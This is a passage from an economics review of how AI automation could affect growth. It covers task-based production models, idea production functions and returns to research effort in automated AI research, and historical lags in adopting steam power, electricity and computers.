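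Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate the effect using the first formula with e = 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. For cognitive work, they start from labour's two-thirds share of GDP and suppose that AI does half of that work for free. This makes s one third, so output is multiplied by (1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19, which they report as an 18 percent increase.

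This calculation probably explains a figure in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog that summarises Jones's article. The blog says GDP would rise 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which it equates with half of all economic inputs, but it gives no elasticity. If AI replaced half of all inputs, a 19 percent gain would require e to be 0.2, since at 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent. The half more likely refers to labour, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's example.

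The 19 percent also leaves out what the displaced workers go on to produce. If they all moved to the remaining labour tasks, doubling the work done there, and capital stayed fixed, the same production function would give a rise of about 48 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth over time. In their model, machines take over one task after another as they become cheaper than people, and this also speeds up research. The first version continues historical trends. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. The second version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, already about twice the recent US rate, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

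The paper is preliminary and its numbers have changed between versions. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, but argues that growth will be at least 30 percent by then because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

In the second formula, if capital's share of income is stable, automation adds roughly x/(1−e) to the growth of output per worker, where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 percent for US private business since 1950. At e = 0.3, this adds 2.4 percentage points, close to the long-run growth rate of US income. For growth of 20 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 13 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, three times the rate in the computer industry.

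The historical estimates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true automation rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

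National statistics may not show for a long time whether some tasks will always need people. In the version of their model that continues historical trends, Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year if 3 percent of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

### When AI can do every essential task

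*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the long run in which AGI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. For physical work, computing power comes bundled with the energy machines need.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and accessory work. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless bottleneck work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The amount of accessory work can stay fixed, at a limited price, while the rest of the economy grows. Live performance, crafts and fine dining may be accessory work.

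In this model the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, that work would fall further and further behind the rest and become more and more valuable, until it was worth spending computing power on it. People may keep some accessory work. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human workers)

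where A is the output from one unit of computing power. Suppose replacing all human workers would take 100 units and the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power. Doubling the actual power raises the total from 200 to 300, so output grows 50 percent. The next doubling raises it by 67 percent, and after many doublings output grows at almost the same rate as computing power.

AGI therefore does not guarantee explosive growth in this model. If computing power grows 5 percent a year, so does output in the long run. If AI also does the research, output growth is a fixed multiple of the growth in computing power. Restrepo takes that growth in computing power as given, so the model cannot be used to estimate how fast the economy could build more computing power.

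Workers earn what it would cost to replace them with computing power. Their wages eventually stop growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are still higher than they would be without AGI, because people could otherwise leave the AGI economy and carry on as before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if people and AI compete for a limited resource such as land.

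Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND report, simulates a similar economy from 2025 to 2045. It compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them:

Tool World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (people + w × AI agents))^0.65

Each agent does the work of w people, with w between 1 and 10. Agents can do any human job, so no task becomes a bottleneck, but they run on computing equipment that the economy has to pay for. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

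| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs raise the mean for Agent World. At the median growth rates, its economy would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. Agent World grows far less than Cunningham's calculation suggests, although both treat AI as a perfect substitute for people, because in many runs the economy cannot afford enough agents. The number of agents that a unit of computing equipment can support varies a thousandfold between runs, and it explains more of the difference between the two worlds than any other input. In about 2 percent of runs, agents are so inefficient and scarce that Tool World grows faster.

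The comparison understates what assistive AI could do. In Tool World, AI speeds up research but does not directly help other workers do their jobs, so GDP in 2045 is only 3 percent higher than without AI. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, TFP is 3 percent higher by 2030, mainly because of such direct help. Sytsma also assumes that AI agents are safe and that workers adjust without friction, so the gap of 3.8 percentage points a year between the mean growth rates is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

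### The dispute over the remaining bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Cunningham points out that if people are still a bottleneck, AI cannot yet do everything they do, so AGI in his sense has not arrived. On this reading, the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's work means that full automation is decades away, which doesn't contradict Cunningham's claim about what would happen after full automation.

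In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated in 2023 how AI able to do most or all human tasks would affect growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20 percent a year in income per person, for a decade or more. Clancy gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance, and Besiroglu gave it 65 percent.

Clancy's main evidence is that earlier automation did not speed up growth. Cranes replaced dockworkers and computers replaced human calculators, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent a year. He compares innovation to an assembly line whose speed depends on its slowest worker. Automating half the line saves no time if the displaced workers leave, but halves the time if they move to the other half. These two cases correspond to the two formulas with e = 0 and s = 0.5.

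Besiroglu answers that earlier machines took over small parts of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. He expects only a few decades between having enough computing power to automate 20 percent of tasks and having enough for 90 percent. He also thinks output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI only ever does three quarters of all tasks. In the second formula, with s = 0.75, that requires an elasticity between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.3 the rise is about sevenfold. A sevenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 10 percent a year, but over a century it is about 2 percent. Clancy could therefore accept Besiroglu's view of the final outcome and still expect ordinary growth.

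**Physical work.** Clancy notes that most tasks require doing something in the physical world, and that capable robots are not guaranteed. Besiroglu expects robots to attract investment, because manufactured goods would stay expensive while knowledge work became cheap. Clancy replies that firms have always had a reason to automate expensive labour, yet growth has not risen as a result. Cunningham and Restrepo assume that AI can do physical work. Without that assumption, the likely gain is much smaller. In Jones and Tonetti's example, automating all cognitive work produces a one-time rise in output of 19 to 48 percent, depending on what the displaced workers do. Even the higher figure, spread over ten years, adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

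Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for the elasticity e on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, while more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the estimates include firms switching tasks from people to machines, whereas e assumes that division stays fixed. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence that e is below one, but a value of 0.9 would also produce a falling share. The uncertainty about e matters most when automation is nearly complete. If 90 percent of tasks become free and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 27-fold at e = 0.3 and 345-fold at GATE's value.

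**Regulation.** Clancy lists professional licences, planning permission and drug trials among the rules that would slow AI down. Cunningham and Besiroglu expect governments and firms to find ways around such rules if the gains are large enough. Clancy objects that the rules may prevent AI from producing the large gains needed to motivate this. His objection is most convincing for the early stages. Once most work is open to AI, a few protected professions would limit the final level of output but still allow a large rise before output reached that limit. If the law reserved 10 percent of tasks for people, output could still rise 27-fold at e = 0.3.

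Clancy does not think any single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but he expects different obstacles to hold back different industries. Industries without obstacles might progress extremely fast, but their products would become so cheap that these industries would account for little of GDP.

**Energy and capital.** Besiroglu argues that a resource limits growth only if it is vital, has no good substitute and cannot expand even tenfold with great effort. Electricity supply could probably expand that much given enough time, but a shortage could still slow growth for years. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, almost four times the 2022 level. If demand then doubled every year, as Cunningham's AI workforce does, it would pass 10,000 gigawatts in 2035 unless chips used less power for the same work. The cost of building the equipment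 also limits growth. In GATE's default run, AI alone takes 24 percent of world output in its first year, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that all investment in buildings and equipment takes 20 percent.

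## Growth models of automated research

In most models of full automation, AI produces goods and services. AI could also raise output by making discoveries. A better battery or scheduling method lets firms produce more from the same labour and equipment, so TFP rises once they use it. Every firm can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine, so economists model research separately from other work.

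### The idea production function

Growth models usually describe research with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy. R is research input, meaning researchers and the equipment they use, and ν is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock:

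growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much the output of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the input produces twice as many new ideas. At λ = 0.5, it produces only about 1.4 times as many, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. At β = 0, constant research effort sustains constant growth. If β is above 0, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

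*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort has had to rise substantially to keep progress at the same rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples. Korinek and colleagues use Bloom's estimates to set β at 2.86 for the US economy as a whole, with λ at 1. At those values, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate of ideas to about a seventh if research effort stays the same. To keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 4.8 percent a year (1.67 × 2.86).

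### The Anthropic Institute's small effect

Korinek and colleagues include this equation in the model behind their three scenarios for 2030. In that model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so it adds to research input only by raising GDP.

In the long run, a lasting rise in research input raises the log of the stock of ideas by λ/β, or about 0.35, times the rise in log research input. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research input in 2030 are both 32 percent (0.28 in logs) above their paths without AI. The stock of ideas therefore moves toward a level about 10 percent above its path without AI (0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098 in logs).

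By the start of 2030, however, only 0.6 percent has arrived, because the growth rate of ideas has risen only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If research input stayed 0.28 higher, half of the long-run gain would take about 13 years to arrive. The contribution to TFP by 2030 is about 0.4 percent, out of a total gain of 13.4 percent.

The result is small partly because the rise in research input is small and recent. If expert-level research assistance instead doubled research input in every field overnight, the stock of ideas would at first grow 3.3 percent a year, with the same values of λ and β. It would be about 12 percent above its old path after ten years and 27 percent above it in the long run. Output per worker would rise about as much once investment adjusted, which would add roughly one percentage point a year to growth in the first decade. That increase would probably be visible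 in national statistics. But doubling is a generous assumption, because an assistant that speeds up reading, coding and analysis does not double the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

Korinek and colleagues describe their figure as likely a lower bound, because discoveries in their model do not improve AI.

### Returns to research effort

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. It measures roughly how many times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. The 0.35 figure from Korinek and colleagues is this ratio for the whole economy.

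The value of r becomes critical when a technology does its own research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on it. A fixed amount of computing power C then supplies research labour of C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

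growth rate of software efficiency = ν × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI does all the work. With r at 0.35 and λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by almost three quarters. With r at 1.5 and λ at 1, each doubling would raise it by about a quarter. (Ord uses the letter r for a different number, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but it exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

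Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were 1.2 to 1.9, several times the figure for the whole economy. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would reach ten times its current pace within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

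These estimates are uncertain because they depend on two growth rates that are not well known. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that research input grows about threefold a year and collects several estimates of efficiency growth. Two of these cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and put efficiency growth at 2.5-fold and threefold a year, which implies an r of 0.8 or 1.0. Estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold, which imply 1.1 and 2.1. The available data therefore do not show whether r is above 1.

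The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and growth becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings of efficiency. If λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.5, but the same speed-up takes about 66 doublings. A low λ means that extra researchers working in parallel add little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could delay an explosion that historical growth rates seem to predict.

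### Research sectors that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. A podcast episode about the paper, *Will AI transform economic growth?*, lists three areas of progress that amplify one another: software quality, hardware quality and general technology. For example, better software designs better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software.

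Spillovers between technologies can accelerate growth even when no sector could sustain the acceleration alone. Suppose a hypothetical economy has two technologies, software and chips, and making software 1 percent better raises its yearly improvement by 0.7 percent. Because the yearly improvement rises by a smaller percentage than the technology itself, software's growth rate falls. Now suppose 1 percent better software also raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.4 percent, while 1 percent better chips raise the yearly improvement in chips by 0.7 percent and in software by 0.4 percent. If both technologies become 1 percent better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, which is more than 1 percent, so growth accelerates.

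With more sectors and unequal effects, the calculation uses a table of how strongly each technology speeds up each of the others. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. In the example it is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite.

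The simulation's six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, which AI developers have not reached, so it is not a forecast from today. The usual view of a singularity in a model is that the equations may describe a period of very fast growth before some limit takes over. Output would not really become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a non-mathematical account of the same ideas, puts the odds that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements rather than estimates from data. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration would also take the longest to do so. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies can put better software to work almost immediately,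 while hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

The economic loop can start before AI has a visible effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can run on a single AI company's revenue, as better models bring in money for more chips and data. Investors can also pay in advance. But local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

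### Why the two models disagree

Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the difference between 0.6 percent more ideas and a singularity comes from what each model assumes rather than from a dispute between two groups of researchers.

| | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI adds to research | It raises GDP, and research gets a share of GDP | It does research tasks itself |
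| Effect of discoveries on AI | None, since each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance | Better software and hardware speed up later research |
| Technologies | One stock of ideas for the whole economy | Several sectors that affect each other |
| Result | 0.6 percent more ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario | A singularity within six years in the simulation |

Even if AI did all research, progress would jump and then slow down if r were 0.35 everywhere. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 1 in some sector, or if several feedback loops together overcame the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case for a large effect therefore depends heavily on evidence that AI software is an unusually productive field of research. That evidence covers only a few years, in which research effort grew very fast, whereas the estimate for the whole economy draws on decades of data.

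### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) helps explain why with a model of AI research. The model assumes that research has bottlenecks like those of a whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research output. The ceiling is about 6 times what people could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, 35 times if it can do three quarters, and about 200 times if it can do seven eighths. The ceiling keeps rising as long as AI keeps halving the share of tasks that need people, but it stops rising if AI remains unable to do some of them.

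A higher ceiling helps only if there are enough AI researchers to reach it, and with a fixed number of chips, having enough of them requires more efficient software. Tadepalli calculates two versions of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without limit. The capability version, based on how fast AI takes over new tasks, is 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency version is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without limit in 49 percent of his simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

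In this model, expanding the range of research tasks AI can do is probably not the main obstacle. A company could reach the milestone of expert-level research assistance and still lack the efficiency gains that would make progress self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which self-amplifying progress need not begin at any particular level of capability. Whether it begins depends on how much each generation of AI helps to build the next and how fast research gets harder. Companies that share improvements can also cross the threshold together even if none would alone.

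Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious limit. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. The limit is weaker if small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Nobody has published data that would show which is the case.

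Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues estimate that current runs take three months or more. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be very fast with a fixed three-month cycle. If each cycle doubled efficiency, it would increase 16-fold in a year. Companies can also train an existing model further instead of starting again.

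### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating with no increase in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research effort × extra research from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms

In this model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first quantity is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and the third quantity is set at 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition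 if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Anthropic staff reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume the gain was roughly zero in February 2025 and spread the fourfold rise over 16 points of the index, which gives about 9 percent per point because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Productivity would have had to rise almost tenfold over those 16 points to average 15 percent per point.

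They consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Labour is also only one input to AI research, so total research rises by less than staff productivity does.

However, the conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on the first quantity. The 9 percent estimate is below the 13 percent threshold that results from a value of 1.2, but just above the threshold of about 8 percent that results from 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher and rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also say that the gains are below the threshold but approaching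 it, though they rely on Cunningham and colleagues' work and do not provide a second estimate.

Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one step need almost no computing power, the total falls by almost half, and further gains have to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will help more with steps where it can easily check its own results.

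### From AI research to the rest of the economy

Faster AI research raises GDP only when the resulting systems do useful work outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check. An AI company could then make years of progress on training methods in a few months while AI became only slightly better at running a clinic or managing a building site. Even broad improvements would affect output only after adoption, as in the task-based estimates.

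Research in medicine, energy and materials faces further delays. An AI researcher can test a change to a program within minutes, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because of regulation, supply chains for specialised materials and the time needed for experiments.

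Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery instantaneous, the first new drug arrives after 8 years instead of 12. The number of drugs could later grow much more if AI proposes many more candidates, but only as fast as hospitals and regulators can expand trials. AI may help more by choosing better candidates, since each failure avoided frees a trial for another drug.

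The idea production function gives a rough estimate of this limit. Suppose physical experiments take 40 percent of research spending in every field, AI makes all other research inputs free, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If researchers stay in their old tasks, research input rises at most 2.5-fold. With r at 0.35, the stock of ideas is then about 17 percent above its old path after ten years and 38 percent above it in the long run. This is a large gain in the level of the stock, but it does not raise the long-run growth rate.

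Evidence from laboratories so far concerns particular tasks and outputs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews studies of AI in science. In drug research, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to spot false leads. A study of papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and paper counts are a poor measure of new ideas. If AI draws researchers to the same data-rich topics, they duplicate more work and λ falls. This effect is not uniform, since basic research on proteins of unknown structure increased after AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

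### Research or ordinary work

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from research. The relative sizes of the two activities support their argument. Research is 3.5 percent of GDP, whereas cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of US workers. Almost all the extra output in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios also comes from ordinary work, although their model leaves out the feedback that could make research matter more.

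In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek also find a stronger case for faster growth from automating production than from automating research. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 argument, the case for production does not depend on faster research. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not cause it alone. This fits the arithmetic above, because research done entirely by AI still slows down when r is below 1.

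One reply is that AI companies may automate their own research first. Chan and colleagues expect this because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is done at companies that have the data and a strong commercial reason to automate it. The direct value of that research would be small, but it could produce the systems that later automate everything else. On this view, research determines when broad automation arrives, even if broad automation then produces most of the additional output.

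In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output pays for the chips and laboratories that research needs, which is another reason not to treat the two as alternatives. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which comes first. If AI research can accelerate on software alone, very capable systems could arrive before AI has changed much of the economy. If it needs far more chips and experiments, AI companies will have to earn or raise the money first, and widespread use of AI in ordinary work would come before the acceleration.

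## How long earlier technologies took to raise productivity

Growth models need an assumption about how long firms take to put a new system to use. Economic historians have measured this delay for steam power, electricity and computers, which they call general purpose technologies because each kept improving for decades and came to be used across much of the economy. All three had their largest measured effect on productivity decades after they first went on sale, but for different reasons.

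### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth. His estimates combine the effects of giving workers more steam equipment and of making steam power and rail transport cheaper to supply.

| Period | Steam engines, points a year | Railways, points a year | Total |
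|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

An earlier version of Crafts's paper on steam puts the lag between Watt's 1769 patent and steam's peak effect on productivity growth at about 80 years. The published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts it at about 100. The figures are consistent because the peak years, 1850–70, fall 81 to 101 years after the patent.

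Most of this delay was the time engineers took to make steam power cheap. Watt's low-pressure engines needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine did with 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 pounds in the early 20th. High pressure required better boilers, which were too expensive for textile mills until the 1840s. In a Lancashire mill, steam power cost £20.4 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8.0 by 1870. Until then, water power was often cheaper, and in 1830 it still supplied as much power as steam did.

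Steam's long lag therefore suggests that an early version of a technology can be impressive but still too expensive for most uses. It is weak evidence that firms are slow to adopt a technology that is already profitable. If AI is delayed for the same reason as steam, faster technical progress would shorten the delay.

Even at its peak, steam added only 0.38 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Crafts's estimate leaves out indirect benefits, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities. He expects these came mostly after 1850, so including them would raise the total without moving the peak earlier.

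### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories were probably using it to drive machinery a year later. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that by 1899 electric light had reached only 3 percent of US homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the motors' share at about 78 percent in 1929.

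US manufacturing productivity surged only after electric motors supplied at least half of the power driving factory machinery. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in the sector grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

How factories first used electricity helps explain the gap. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Devine describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but work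 on the factory floor didn't change.

Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft, so they could place the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building. Materials moved through faster, and managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

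Few firms did this before the 1920s because it meant scrapping plants that still worked. Power was also expensive until large central stations brought the price down, after political changes had freed utilities from town-by-town regulation. David and Wright give equal weight to a change in the labor market that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped in 1914, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer.

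Electricity was only one cause of the surge, but two findings suggest it was a major one. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. TFP rose 76 percent over the decade in manufacturing, but about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

### Computers after Solow's remark

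In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labour productivity had grown 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* puts the rate for 1979 to 1997 at only 1.2 percent. Growth then picked up. Crafts uses estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to separate the growth that came from information and communications technology (ICT) from the rest.

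| Points a year, US business outside farming | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From ICT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

On these figures, ICT explains the entire acceleration after 1995. It also accounted for half of all productivity growth in the period when Solow made his remark. Computers were already raising productivity, but the other sources of growth were too weak for total growth to look strong. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) concludes that ICT's contribution was already relatively large before 1995. It was larger than steam's had ever been, although part of the difference arises because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts's figures suggest that this adjustment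 adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to ICT's contribution.

Rising productivity in the ICT industry itself contributed 0.77 of the 1.79 points, although the industry produced only 2.5 percent of output. A technology can therefore raise national productivity while most of the firms that buy it are still learning to use it. US productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, which fits a one-time rise in the level of productivity better than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

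### Adoption lags across many technologies

Economists have also measured lags for dozens of technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. The economists infer the arrival date from the shape of the later growth in use.

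| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 60 years. The abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the only two in the data are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. These two lags also exaggerate the speed of adoption, because Fink and colleagues count everyone who lives within range of a mobile signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

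The exceptions are mostly physical equipment. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. Both were far too expensive for wide use at the time, so much of the lag, as with steam, was spent waiting for a cheaper product.

The date a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how much people there use it. Developing economies use the average technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, and the internet about 44 percent as intensively. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed while the gap in use widened. An AI service on the internet can arrive almost everywhere within months of its release, so the important lag for AI is between arrival and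 intensive use.

### From a lag to a growth rate

A short lag and a long one can lead to the same eventual level of output, but they produce very different growth on the way:

growth contribution in a year = eventual gain × rise in the adoption share that year

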